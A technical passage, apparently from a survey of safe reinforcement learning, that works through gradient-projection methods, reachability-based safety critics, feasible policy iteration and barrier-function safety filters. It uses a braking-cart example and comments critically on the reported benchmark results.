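PCRPO uses the combined update only when the cost is close to the budget, within a margin that Gu and colleagues call the slack. For a simulated walking robot, the budget was 40 and the slack was 20 in each direction. When the cost was above 60, updates only lowered the cost, and when it was below 20, they only raised the return. Between 20 and 60, they did both. This middle range makes switching between the two aims less abrupt than in CRPO.

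A fixed band can leave part of the budget unused. If the gradients keep conflicting, the combined update continues to lower the cost below 40 until it reaches 20, when the reward updates take over. Gu and colleagues also tried a band that shrank to zero during training, and the cost settled at the budget.

On the walking and standing-up tasks, PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO and had a lower safety cost. The researchers started optimizing safety only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration, so these results provide little evidence about safety during training. In a hopping task and a four-legged running task from another collection, PCRPO kept its safety cost within the limit, while two methods that use multipliers exceeded it.

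### Balancing the two directions

A drawback of equal weights is that the update depends on how the rewards are scaled. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the reward direction becomes $(40, 0)$ and the average of the projected directions becomes $(10, 10.5)$. Per unit of step size, this update still lowers the cost by 0.5 but raises the return by 400, and nearly all of the movement now comes from the projected reward direction.

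The cone-constrained policy optimization (CCPO) of Hao and colleagues uses the same projections but weights each one by the length of the other original gradient:

$$v = \frac{\lVert g_s\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert + \lVert g_s\rVert}\, g_r^+ \;+\; \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_r\rVert + \lVert g_s\rVert}\, g_s^+ .$$

The name refers to the cone of all positive combinations of the two projected directions. Each combination improves both aims to first order. Here $g_s$ lowers a learned measure of long-term risk instead of expected cost, but the geometry is the same.

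In the example, the weights are 0.26 and 0.74, and the update is $(0.52, 1.26)$. It raises the return by 2.09 and lowers the risk by 0.74. With rewards ten times larger, the update is $(0.68, 1.65)$, which points in the same direction.

These weights make the update bisect the angle between $g_r$ and $g_s$. Scaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them would give the same direction without any projection. In CCPO, the projection therefore affects only the length of the step.

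A direction that improves both aims at first may stop doing so further along, because the gradients change with the parameters. Let $L_r$ and $L_s$ be the fastest rates at which the return gradient and the risk gradient can change. For an update of step size $\eta$ in direction $v$, the risk falls by at least

$$\eta\, g_s \cdot v - \tfrac12 L_s\, \eta^2 \lVert v\rVert^2 ,$$

and a matching formula holds for the return. Hao and colleagues prove that with their weights, every conflicting update strictly improves both aims if

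$$0 < \eta < \min\Big\{\frac{1}{2L_r},\; \frac{1}{2L_s}\Big\}.$$

This limit does not depend on the angle between the gradients or on their lengths. With equal weights, the safe range of step sizes can become tiny. If $L_s = 1$, following the average $(1, 1.5)$ is certain to lower the risk for step sizes up to 0.31, but making the rewards ten times larger reduces this limit to 0.005. The same change reduces CCPO's limit only from 0.79 to 0.61.

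Gu and colleagues prove only that a combined update in PCRPO improves the sum of the two objectives. They also state that the method converges to the best performance, but their proof shows only that each step makes progress, and ever smaller gains can level off below the best performance.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proofs for CCPO and PCRPO assume exact gradients, but training provides only estimates from a limited number of runs. Suppose the true safety direction is $(-1, 1)$ but the estimate is $(-0.2, 1)$. PCRPO's update is then $(1.92, 0.88)$, which raises the cost by about 1.04 per unit of step size. CCPO's update, $(0.78, 0.95)$, improves safety, but only by 0.17 per unit. CCPO's practical version also omits a factor that the exact risk gradient applies to later steps of a run. Nobody knows $L_r$ and $L_s$ for a neural network, so the designer cannot check the step-size condition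 and has to tune the step size by experiment.

Projection produces no update when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With $g_r = (4, 0)$ and $g_s = (-1, 0)$, for example, both projected directions are zero. The gradients for the cart's resting position are opposed in this way, because moving outward always raises both the reward and the cost. PCRPO would therefore stop as soon as the position entered the slack band, wherever the band began. CCPO follows the safety direction alone when the gradients are almost opposed, so it would move the cart back to the limit at $p = 1$.

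Training leads towards exact opposition between the reward and safety gradients, even in a network with thousands of parameters. Fan and colleagues derive that, at the constrained optimum of a smooth problem where the policy uses its whole budget, the reward gradient is a multiple of the cost gradient, so $g_r$ and $g_s$ are exactly opposed. A projected update can achieve less as the policy approaches this optimum. For given gradient lengths, CCPO's first-order gains are proportional to the squared sine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 0.5 at 135 degrees and 0.008 at 175. Near the optimum, sampling noise can easily outweigh these gains.

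The gradients can also be opposed when the policy is not at the constrained optimum. They are opposed at every resting position of the cart between 1 and 2, but only 1.3 is the best position for an allowance of 0.3. Requiring updates to improve both aims gives no basis for choosing 1.3 over 1.1. A policy at 1.1 should give up some safety to earn more reward, and a policy at 1.5 should give up some reward to be safer.

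CCPO has no cost budget. Hao and colleagues prove that it brings the risk close to the lowest achievable level in a finite number of updates, keeps it there, and then reaches a policy from which no small change improves the return without raising the risk. CCPO therefore suits a requirement to avoid all violations better than a CMDP does. The proof assumes that the risk gradient is never small while the risk is well above its minimum. This rules out dangerous policies that no small parameter change would make safer, but a deep network may well have such policies.

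### CCPO in tests

Hao and colleagues first tested CCPO on the braking car, where they could compute the best possible policy. The controller had to stop the car before an obstacle while keeping speed, braking effort and sudden changes in acceleration low. After 1,600 updates, CCPO stopped in time from all 15 starting states, and its task cost averaged 1.05% above the optimum. In a second evaluation, its task cost averaged 1.42% above the optimum and was 4.90% above it in the worst case. CPO also always stopped in time, but its task cost averaged 39.44% above the optimum. Three other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, failed to stop in time from at least one starting state.

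Fifteen starting states are too few to support a claim about rare failures, and the researchers did not include PCRPO in this test. They did include it on four Safety Gymnasium tasks where different robots must reach goals. The table gives the violation rate and mean return over the last tenth of training, averaged over five random seeds. CCPO extends the learned risk signal of feasible region iteration (FRI), an earlier method.

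| Robot | CCPO | PCRPO | CPO | FRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 4.9%, 23.7 | 42.8%, 22.0 | 50.2%, 22.4 | 4.8%, 18.1 |
| Car | 0.5%, 28.6 | 11.9%, 24.9 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 6.6%, 30.7 |
| Four-legged | 0.3%, 25.1 | 16.8%, 8.8 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 8.3%, 10.1 |
| Race car | 4.5%, 13.9 | 6.6%, 15.2 | 26.1%, 17.7 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

CCPO had the lowest violation rate on three tasks and nearly the lowest on the fourth. On the race car, its low violation rate came with the lowest return of the four methods in the table. Comparing violation rates favors CCPO because CPO and PCRPO try to stay within a cost budget rather than avoid every violation.

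The results also don't show how much the update rule contributed. On the point robot task, PCRPO had a violation rate of 42.8% even though it uses projection. FRI, which uses a risk signal like CCPO's but a different kind of update, had a rate of 4.8%. This suggests that the risk signal mattered more on that task than gradient projection. But FRI was less safe than CCPO on the other three tasks, so the signal alone isn't enough. Training a version of PCRPO on CCPO's risk signal would have separated the two effects.

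### Steering towards the budget

The boundary-seeking policy gradient of Fan and colleagues is for requirements with a cost budget, and it tries to use the budget in full. Its update has two parts:

$$v = g_r^+ - \beta\,(J_c - d)\,\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert}.$$

The first part raises the return without changing the cost, and the method uses it whether or not the gradients conflict. The second part moves the cost towards the budget from above or below, and the designer sets its strength with $\beta$.

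In the example, with $\beta = 1$, a policy whose cost equals the budget moves along $(2, 2)$. A policy whose cost is 2 below the budget moves along $(3.41, 0.59)$, which raises both the return and the cost. One whose cost is 2 above the budget moves along $(0.59, 3.41)$, which lowers the cost and still raises the return slightly. The cart's resting position would settle at 1.3 from either side, where projection alone gets stuck.

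The update is equivalent to using a multiplier that the algorithm recalculates each time. For the example's budget, the multiplier is 2, since $g_r - 2g_c = (2, 2)$. Because it doesn't depend on past violations, it can't lag behind the policy.

The method can do harm when the constraint is loose. Suppose the best policy for reward alone has a cost of 10 and the budget is 25. Fan and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the budget if gradients are exact and the cost gradient never vanishes. The method would then raise the cost by 15 without improving the reward, and might even lower the reward. Designers should use it only after a reward-only training run has shown that the policy with the highest reward exceeds the budget.

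Fan and colleagues tested the method on one navigation task against CRPO and another gradient method, ESPO. It earned the most reward and kept its cost near the budget, while the other two kept theirs well below it. They measured success by the distance between cost and budget, so with a budget of 25, costs of 27 and 23 count as equally good. If the budget is a firm limit, the designer would have to aim below it to leave room for error.

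KFCPO, by Lim and Yoo, changes the weights of the two gradients smoothly as the average cost $c$ of a run approaches the budget. The weight on safety is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,(c - \lambda d)}},$$

and the weight on reward is $1 - w$. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the cost at which the weights are equal, and $k$ sets how sharply they change. When the gradients conflict, KFCPO projects only the safety direction, which in the example gives $(4(1-w),\, w)$. This lowers the cost only if $w$ is above 0.8. With a budget of 25, $\lambda = 0.8$ and $k = 0.5$, the weight reaches 0.8 at a cost of about 22.8. Below that, the update raises the cost, which Lim and Yoo consider acceptable because the policy is still within its budget.

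KFCPO also replaces conjugate gradients with K-FAC, which approximates the matrix $H$ one network layer at a time, and it undoes any update that changes the policy too much. Lim and Yoo compared it with six other methods on four navigation tasks. On the two goal-reaching tasks, its return was 50.2% and 10.3% higher than that of the next best method that stayed within the budget. With the point robot, CPO had a higher return than KFCPO, but its cost was 28.05, which exceeded the budget, while KFCPO's was 21.46. On the two button-pressing tasks, only KFCPO stayed within the budget, though all methods earned little reward.

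The evaluation used three training runs of one million steps for each method, with small networks and default settings for the competing methods. It didn't test K-FAC, the weights and the undoing of updates separately, so any of the three could be responsible for the improvement.

### Conflict while collecting data

All these methods change the policy's parameters. *Off-policy* algorithms learn from stored transitions, which other policies may have collected. They can also resolve the conflict earlier, when they choose which actions to try. They often use a separate exploration policy that shifts each action towards a higher estimated return. Without a limit on cost, this shift can lead the agent into danger.

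COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, restricts that shift. At each step, its critics estimate how small changes to the action would affect the return and the future cost. If the predicted cost is within the limit, the algorithm explores in the direction of higher return. If not, it starts from the combined direction $g_r - \lambda g_c$, where $\lambda$ is the usual multiplier, and finds the nearest direction that neither lowers the return nor raises the cost.

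Suppose the example's gradients described changes to a two-part action, with equal randomness in both parts and $\lambda = 1$. The combined direction would be $(3, 1)$, which raises the cost, so COX-Q would replace it with $(2, 2)$, which leaves the predicted cost unchanged. The rule therefore keeps exploration from raising the predicted cost but doesn't always lower it.

COX-Q also limits how far the action can shift. For example, if the predicted cost is 4, the limit is 5, and the chosen direction adds 2 units of cost per unit of distance, the action can shift by at most 0.5. If the cost is already over the limit and the direction would raise it further, COX-Q doesn't shift the action at all. Over longer periods, it reduces the maximum shift when recent costs have been too high.

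On four simulated walking and running tasks with a speed limit, the algorithm kept the safety cost incurred during data collection near or below the budget for most of training. Versions without the exploration rule earned similar returns, so the rule mainly affected safety during training, and most of the gain in return came from the improved critics.

The driving tests were harder. At an intersection without traffic lights, COX-Q had 12 collisions in 2,000 test runs, compared with 18 for ORAC and 23 for CAL, an earlier method with cautious cost estimates. During training, CAL had 739 collisions and off-road events, COX-Q had 1,123, and ORAC had 3,589. At a T-junction, COX-Q again had the fewest collisions in tests, with 21, but slightly more unsafe events in training than CAL. Each method was trained only once, so differences as small as 12 versus 18 collisions could be due to chance.

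The exploration rule also depends on accurate cost critics. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule doesn't effectively control the cost early in training, when the critics have been trained on little data.

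## Learning which states can be kept safe

Most of the critics described so far predict a sum of future costs, which is not enough to tell whether the agent can still avoid a violation. The agent can tell this from the safety value, which is positive exactly when every available policy leads to a violation. It can learn this value from transitions in much the same way as it learns a return.

### A recursive equation for peak harm

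The peak harm of a run is the larger of the harm now and the peak harm over the rest of the run:

$$\max\big(h(s_0), h(s_1), h(s_2), \dots\big) = \max\big\{h(s_0),\; \max\big(h(s_1), h(s_2), \dots\big)\big\}.$$

The agent cannot change the present harm. The best it can do is choose the action whose next state $s'$ has the lowest safety value, so

$$V_h(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\; \min_a V_h(s')\big\}.$$

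An equation like this, which relates the value of a state to the value of the next one, is called a *Bellman equation*. Without the minimum, the same equation gives the peak harm that a fixed policy will cause. Both versions assume deterministic dynamics.

An agent that knows only $V_h$ cannot compare actions, because it does not know which state each action leads to. It therefore learns a value for each pair of state and action, the lowest peak harm achievable after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

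$$Q_h(s,a) = \max\big\{h(s),\; \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\big\}.$$

Suppose the cart is at $p = 0.6$ with speed 0.8, and each step lasts 0.1. If it brakes fully now and keeps braking, it stops at 0.96, so $Q_h = -0.04$ for full braking. If it coasts for one step before braking, it stops at 1.04, so $Q_h = 0.04$ for coasting. The current state is feasible, but coasting for one step would lead to an infeasible one.

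### Learning the value from transitions

With known dynamics, engineers can compute the safety value on a grid of states using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, but the grid becomes too large for machines with many joints. Starting from a guess and applying the Bellman equation to sampled transitions avoids the grid, but it can give a wrong answer because the equation has many wrong solutions. For example, if no state has a harm above 3, a value of 3 in every state satisfies the equation, so updates would never correct a critic that started with those values.

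Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version that avoids this problem:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\; \min_a V(s')\big\}.$$

Suppose the cart rests at $p = 0.5$, where the harm is −0.5, and the critic's estimate is 3. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first update gives $0.1 \times (-0.5) + 0.9 \times 3 = 2.65$. Each further update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate converges to −0.5. An update that always shrinks errors in this way is a *contraction*, which guarantees a single solution.

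The minimum over actions is hard to compute when actions are continuous. Zhang and colleagues train a backup policy $\mu$ to supply it. One update of their safety critic works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a stored transition from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$. Any policy may have chosen the action.
2. The backup policy proposes an action for $s'$.
3. A slowly changing copy of the critic, $\bar Q$, estimates the peak harm after that action.
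4. The algorithm computes the target $y = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, \bar Q(s', \mu(s'))\}$ and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it.
5. It adjusts the backup policy towards actions with a lower $Q$.

In the example above, the stored action might be coasting, which takes the cart from 0.6 to 0.68 at speed 0.8. Suppose the critic's estimate for coasting is wrongly −0.05, and the copy's estimate for full braking in the next state is 0.02. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $-0.004 + 0.0198 = 0.0158$. Repeated updates toward this target raise the critic's estimate above zero, which correctly marks coasting as unsafe.

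A poor backup policy makes feasible states look infeasible, because the target includes harm that a better policy would avoid. Infeasible states can also look feasible, because the backup policy favors actions with low estimated harm, and these tend to be actions whose harm the critic underestimates. Averaging over several critics can help, as can letting the backup policy control some of the training runs, so that the data include the actual results of its actions.

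When Zhang and colleagues included the backup runs in their cart test, all runs from feasible starting states were safe. Without the backup runs, the share of safe runs averaged 83.87% over three training seeds, with a standard deviation of 27.92 points. Two seeds at 100% and one at about 52% would produce these figures, so leaving out the backup runs may have no effect on safety for most seeds but greatly reduce it for a few.

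### The error from discounting

The discount changes the value being learned, and it can change the sign. Suppose the harm is −1 until an unavoidable violation with a harm of 1, which then persists. At the violation, the discounted value is 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value one step earlier is $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.8$, and two steps earlier it is $-0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.62$. In general, $n$ steps before the violation,

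$$V = 2\gamma^n - 1 .$$

Seven steps before the violation, the critic's value is −0.04, so it labels the state feasible even though nothing can prevent the violation. More training would not help, because −0.04 is the exact solution of the discounted equation.

The error is always in this dangerous direction, because discounting mixes in the present harm, which is never above the peak, and so can only lower the value. With a discount factor closer to 1, the sign becomes wrong only farther from the violation, but learning is slower. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the sign is wrong at 69 or more steps before the violation, and each update removes only 1% of an initial error instead of 10%.

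Mild violations are easier to miss. If the harm at the violation is 0.1 instead of 1, the value with $\gamma = 0.9$ is already −0.01 one step earlier. The cart at $p = 0.66$ with speed 0.8 will overshoot by 0.02 even under full braking. Its discounted value is −0.08 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.008 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so only the larger $\gamma$ gives the right sign.

Researchers often start with a low discount factor and raise it during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks several steps ahead. The method follows a recorded run for a random number of steps $n$ and takes the highest harm it finds. It also includes the critic's estimate for the state after those steps, but only with probability $\delta^n$. Sometimes leaving out the estimate is enough to make the update a contraction. Looking further ahead makes the learned value more accurate, so the designer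 no longer has to trade accuracy against stable learning through a single number.

They tested how well critics predict whether a simulated humanoid will lose its balance under a given policy. A critic trained with the discounted equation labelled 49.31% of the states that lead to a fall as safe, while one trained with their new equation labelled 0.21% as safe. Discounting may not explain most of this gap. Each update of the discounted critic uses only the next step, so information about a fall travels back one step per update. The new equation reduces to the discounted one with a factor of 0.99 when it is restricted to one step, and this version did about as badly, at 47.42%. Using two steps on average barely changes the equation's exact solution, yet it lowered the rate to 31.91%, which suggests that slow learning is at least part of the cause.

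The new critic's advantage was smaller on a physical humanoid. In the balance task, it missed 20.31% of the doomed states, compared with 45.21% for the discounted critic. In a task with balls thrown at the robot, it missed 30.54%, compared with 72.20%. Shorter look-aheads did slightly better in the balance task, possibly because noisy sensors make the distant future hard to predict.

Another option is to change the equation so that discounting does not move the boundary. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proposes such an equation, and in its numerical experiments the learned boundary agreed with the one from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis.

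### Counting down to a violation

*Feasible Policy Iteration* uses a different quantity, the *constraint decay function*. If a policy first violates the constraint $N$ steps after state $s$, then

$$F(s) = \gamma^{N},$$

and $F(s) = 0$ if it never does. The function satisfies

$$F(s) = c(s) + \big(1 - c(s)\big)\,\gamma\, F(s'),$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Seven steps before a violation, with $\gamma = 0.9$, it is 0.48. It is positive for every state from which the policy will fail, however distant the violation, so discounting does not move the boundary.

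In practice the boundary still moves, because a neural network almost never outputs exactly zero. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a state as feasible if the estimate is at most 0.1. With their discount factor of 0.97, this accepts any state in which the violation is at least 76 steps away. Halving the threshold raises this minimum to 98 steps. In their tests on eight tasks, it also lowered the average return from 0.938 to 0.878, where 1 is the return of an algorithm trained without constraints.

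The decay function supports an algorithm called *feasible policy iteration*, which repeats three steps:

1. Compute the current policy's return from each state.
2. Compute $F$, and with it the set of states from which the policy stays safe.
3. Improve the policy. Inside that set, choose the actions with the highest return among those that keep the agent inside. Outside it, choose the actions with the lowest $F$.

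The earlier policy that never brakes harder than 0.5 carries the cart over the limit from $p = 0.5$ and speed 0.8. If the third step replaces gentle braking with full braking wherever the old policy would fail, the cart is at 0.71 with speed 0.5 after three time steps of full braking. From there, even the old policy stops it at 0.985, so the starting state has become safe under the new policy.

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, from one round to the next, the policy's safe set never shrinks and the return inside it never falls. The safe set eventually covers the whole feasible set. A multiplier method gives no such guarantee for its intermediate policies. The proof requires finitely many states, deterministic dynamics and exact values, so with neural networks it gives reason to expect steady progress but does not guarantee it.

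The decay function ignores severity. A scratch and a crash seven steps away have the same value, and a policy that minimizes $F$ in a doomed state delays the violation without trying to make it milder. The constraint aggregation function of Hao and colleagues, which supplies the risk signal in CCPO, replaces the binary $c(s)$ with a graded score $u(s)$. The score is 0 in safe states and approaches 1 as the violation gets worse:

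$$F(s) = u(s) + \gamma\,\big(1 - u(s)\big)\,F(s').$$

With a binary score, this reduces to the decay function. With very small scores, it becomes proportional to the discounted sum of violations. For scores in between, it depends on both severity and duration, so it does not measure peak harm. A violation with a score of 0.1 that begins seven steps away gives a value of 0.048 if it is brief and 0.25 if it persists.

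The table compares the functions on the earlier example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a score of 0.5 for the violation.

| Function | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 7 steps before | Never violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Discounted safety value | 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.04 | −1 |
| Constraint decay | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Constraint aggregation | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0 |

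Hao and colleagues prove that their function is zero exactly where the policy stays safe. Their implementation uses a smoothed measure of violation that is slightly positive even in safe states, so it also needs a small threshold. A threshold of 0.05 would miss the brief, mild violation above. Hao and colleagues also note that the signal fades once the agent is deep in a violation, so it is better at preventing violations than at ending them.

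### What to aim for when a violation is unavoidable

A requirement to avoid every violation gives no guidance in an infeasible state, because no policy meets it. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the goal in two, following earlier work:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{feasible } s:&\quad \max_\pi\; V_r^\pi(s) \quad \text{subject to } V_h^\pi(s) \le 0,\\
\text{infeasible } s:&\quad \min_\pi\; V_h^\pi(s),
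\end{aligned}$$

where $V_r^\pi$ is the policy's return and $V_h^\pi$ its peak harm. From $p = 0.8$ and speed 0.8, for example, full braking keeps the cart's peak harm to 0.12 in continuous time, while braking at 0.5 lets it reach 0.44.

From the cart's infeasible starting states, the learned controller had a mean peak harm of 0.1499, the same as the best possible controller. A fixed penalty with a weight of 100 did equally well, so the cart is too easy to show whether the split goal is needed. The humanoid is a harder test. When pushed towards a protected area in simulation, it learned to give up its balance and fall away from it. In the runs where every method failed, the learned controller went 0.153 into the area on average, compared with 0.165 for the best setting of the simple filter. The learned controller's return was 80, compared with about 116 for the filter.

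The second half of the goal, minimizing peak harm, does not account for how long a violation lasts. If the cart is at rest at $p = 1.1$, its peak harm is 0.1 whether it returns at once or stays there forever, so the objective does not favor returning. A designer who cares about duration has to add a penalty for it or use a function such as constraint aggregation.

Disturbances also change which states can be kept safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) counts a state as feasible only if some policy keeps it safe against the worst disturbance within a known bound. If a gust can cancel up to 0.2 of the cart's braking, its stopping distance at speed 0.8 grows from 0.32 to 0.4, and a cart at $p = 0.65$ moving at that speed is no longer feasible. The method trains a separate safety policy against a simulated opponent that chooses the disturbances,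 and the task policy copies the safety policy in infeasible states.

### Training with a learned safety value

The split goal seems to require knowing the feasible set in advance. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gets round this with a multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, computed by a neural network. The policy minimizes

$$-\,Q_r(s, \pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\, Q_h(s, \pi(s)),$$

where $Q_r$ estimates the return and $Q_h$ the peak harm under the current policy.

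The multiplier rises where $Q_h$ is positive and falls, to a minimum of zero, where it is negative. Well inside the feasible set, the multiplier is zero and the policy maximizes reward. In an infeasible state, $Q_h$ stays positive whatever the policy does, so the multiplier climbs to a large cap, where the harm term dominates and the policy minimizes peak harm. Training thus automatically separates feasible from infeasible states, although the reward still has a slight influence in infeasible states because the cap is finite.

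$Q_h$ describes the current policy rather than the best one, so no backup policy is necessary, but a state can look infeasible merely because the policy is still poor. The paper proves convergence to a locally optimal policy if there are finitely many states, the critics learn much faster than the policy, and the policy learns much faster than the multiplier.

In one test, a simulated drone had to follow a circle that extended beyond its permitted range of altitudes. The method learned to follow the circle closely within that range without leaving it. A competitor that used a hand-designed safety condition also had no violations, but its drone only flew back and forth horizontally. The method had more violations early in training, because it explores the edge of the feasible set. Its use of multipliers also makes training unstable. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on their cart, the results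 varied widely between training seeds.

### The safety paradox

As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations from which to learn any of these functions, a problem Yang and colleagues call the *safety paradox*. The critic then gets worse, and the policy that relies on it may become unsafe again. Sparse rewards are a milder problem, because each success makes further rewards more common.

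Their proof concerns the decay function. Suppose an algorithm estimates $F(s)$ by averaging $\gamma^N$ over $K$ runs from $s$. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of $N$, the number of steps to the first violation. The expected error, as a fraction of the true value, is at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}} .$$

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so $\mu$ rises and $\gamma^\mu$ shrinks, which increases the second term. Yang and colleagues also prove that $\sigma^2$ does not fall, and usually rises, in states far from the violation. They divide the path to a violation into stages and show that each stage adds variance, and a safer policy is more likely to step back and repeat a stage.

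To illustrate the effect, suppose an agent follows a random walk that starts ten steps from a hazard, moving towards it with probability $q$ at each step and away from it otherwise. The mean time to reach the hazard is $10/(2q-1)$, with a variance of $40q(1-q)/(2q-1)^3$. The paper's version overstates the variance by a factor of ten, but this does not affect the conclusion. The table uses $\gamma = 0.97$ and 100 runs, and its last column shows the standard error calculated directly for the random walk.

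| Chance of moving towards the hazard | Mean steps | Variance | Upper bound on error | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 | 7 | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 50 | 1,200 | 521% | 6.1% |

The error grows by a factor of about eight, far less than the bound suggests. The actual error also shrinks with more runs, but the bound's second term does not. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the error grows, but not of how much. It also applies only to states from which both policies eventually fail, with a finite average time to failure. The extension to critics that learn from single transitions, which are the ones people use, is an informal argument.

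### A second policy that seeks violations

To restore the missing data, Yang and colleagues add a second policy, trained to violate the constraint as soon as possible. Their algorithm, *feasible dual policy iteration*, activates this second policy when the task policy's critic classifies more than 95% of recent states as feasible. The second policy then collects half of the transitions, and the total number collected stays the same.

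These transitions come from states that the task policy would seldom visit. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each transition by how likely the task policy was to take the same actions up to that point, relative to the policy that collected the data. If the task policy was half as likely to take each of ten actions, the weight is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. The weights quickly become too small to be useful, so the algorithm also keeps the two policies similar by limiting the KL divergence between them to 5. This limit is loose, because it still allows the weights to shrink by an average factor of about 150 per action, and they can vanish over a long run.

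The researchers trained on 14 Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. Averaged over the tasks, the algorithm had the lowest cost of the nine methods tested, and its return was almost equal to the highest. The table gives the mean number of unsafe steps per run, followed by the return, for four of the tasks. The fixed-penalty method is built on a different, very strong algorithm.

| Task | With second policy | Without it | Fixed penalty |
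|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 0.09, 25.77 | 0.61, 26.45 | 0.58, 24.65 |
| Pushing a box | 0.44, 22.71 | 0.78, 19.05 | 0.38, 21.13 |
| Hopping | 0.33, 3,119 | 2.23, 2,948 | 6.70, 3,122 |
| Humanoid running | 0.01, 5,270 | 0.09, 5,351 | 0.05, 5,229 |

The version without the second policy is otherwise the same algorithm, so comparing the two shows what the second policy contributes. In most tasks, it raised the share of violations in the stored data about tenfold. With it, the critic's errors clustered much more tightly around zero in the four tasks where the researchers measured them, on 100,000 states each. Without it, the algorithm kept having sudden bursts of violations late in training. Even so, the fixed penalty came close on several tasks, and in the pushing task the differences in cost are within the spread between seeds.

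Relying too much on the second policy can also raise the cost. When Yang and colleagues lowered the activation threshold from 95% to 50%, the average cost on eight tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.020 times the unconstrained level. Doubling the KL limit to 10 raised it to 0.060. In both cases, the transitions probably differed too much from those of the task policy for the weights to correct the difference.

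The method needs a simulator because the second policy steers through hazards, and each such run would crash a real machine. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. For learning on real machines, they suggest causing the violations inside a learned model of the dynamics. In either case, the critic learns the feasible set of the simulated machine, and that set is too large if the real machine has weaker brakes.

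## Correcting unsafe actions with a safety filter

The training methods so far build safety into the task policy, so one bad output from that policy can still cause a violation. A *safety filter* checks each action just before the machine executes it. It passes safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. In its standard form, it makes the smallest change that keeps the next state feasible:

$$F(s, a) = \arg\min_{a'}\; \lVert a' - a\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{the state after } a' \text{ is feasible}.$$

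At $p = 0.6$ with speed 0.8 and steps of 0.1, the cart stays inside the limit if it brakes fully, but not if it coasts for one step first. If it brakes at 0.5 for one step, its speed falls to 0.75, and it can then stop at exactly 1. The filter therefore passes every action from −1 to −0.5 and replaces any other action the task policy proposes, even full acceleration, with −0.5.

To correct unsafe actions, a safety filter needs information about which actions lead to feasible states, and that depends on the unknown dynamics. Filters differ mainly in where this information comes from.

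### Barrier conditions

A *barrier function* $b$ gives each state a number that is non-negative in safe states. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, describe the usual condition for a system that moves in steps:

$$b(s') \ge \rho\, b(s), \qquad 0 \le \rho \le 1.$$

After $k$ steps, $b$ is at least $\rho^k$ times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. The constant $\rho$ controls how fast the machine may approach the edge.

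For a cart moving right, a good barrier is the distance that would remain between the cart and the limit after it stopped. At $p = 0.6$ and speed 0.8, the limit is 0.4 away and the stopping distance is 0.36, so $b = 0.04$. With $\rho = 0$, the next value of $b$ only has to be non-negative, so the cart must brake at 0.5 or harder, as before. With $\rho = 0.5$, the next value must be at least 0.02, so the cart must brake at 0.75 or harder.

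A large $\rho$ also restricts the cart where there is no danger. In the middle of the track at speed 0.5, the barrier is 0.85, and full acceleration would lower it to 0.74. With $\rho = 0.9$ the next value must be at least 0.765, so the filter reduces the acceleration from 1 to 0.58.

The condition protects the machine only if some available action satisfies it in every state where $b \ge 0$. The plain distance to the limit, $b = 1 - p$, does not meet this requirement. For example, at $p = 0.8$ and speed 0.8, $b$ is 0.2 and will fall to 0.12 after one step under every action, but with $\rho = 0.9$ the condition requires it to be at least 0.18.

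Engineers often avoid the search for a valid barrier by simplifying the model. If the agent could set its velocity directly, the distance to the limit would be a valid barrier. In continuous time the condition becomes $\nabla b \cdot v \ge -\alpha b$, where $\alpha$ plays the part of $(1-\rho)/\Delta t$. The smallest correction then has a simple formula. When the proposed velocity $v$ breaks the condition, the filter returns

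$$v + \frac{-\alpha b - \nabla b\cdot v}{\lVert \nabla b\rVert^2}\,\nabla b .$$

Suppose a robot is 0.4 from a wall on its right, $\alpha = 1$, and the policy proposes the velocity $(0.8, 0.3)$. The filter returns $(0.4, 0.3)$, which halves the speed towards the wall and leaves the motion parallel to it unchanged. Yang and colleagues prove that this continuous-time rule also nearly satisfies the step-by-step condition, with an error that approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

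The simplification leaves out the limit on acceleration. On the cart, the rule permits any speed up to $\alpha(1-p)$. With $\alpha = 3$, the permitted speed at $p = 0.6$ is 1.2, and a cart moving that fast cannot stop before $p = 1.32$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the permitted speed at $p = 0.5$ is 0.25, although the cart could safely travel at 1 there. A cart that starts at rest in the middle then needs nearly five units of time to reach $p = 0.9$, compared with about 1.6 under the best safe policy.

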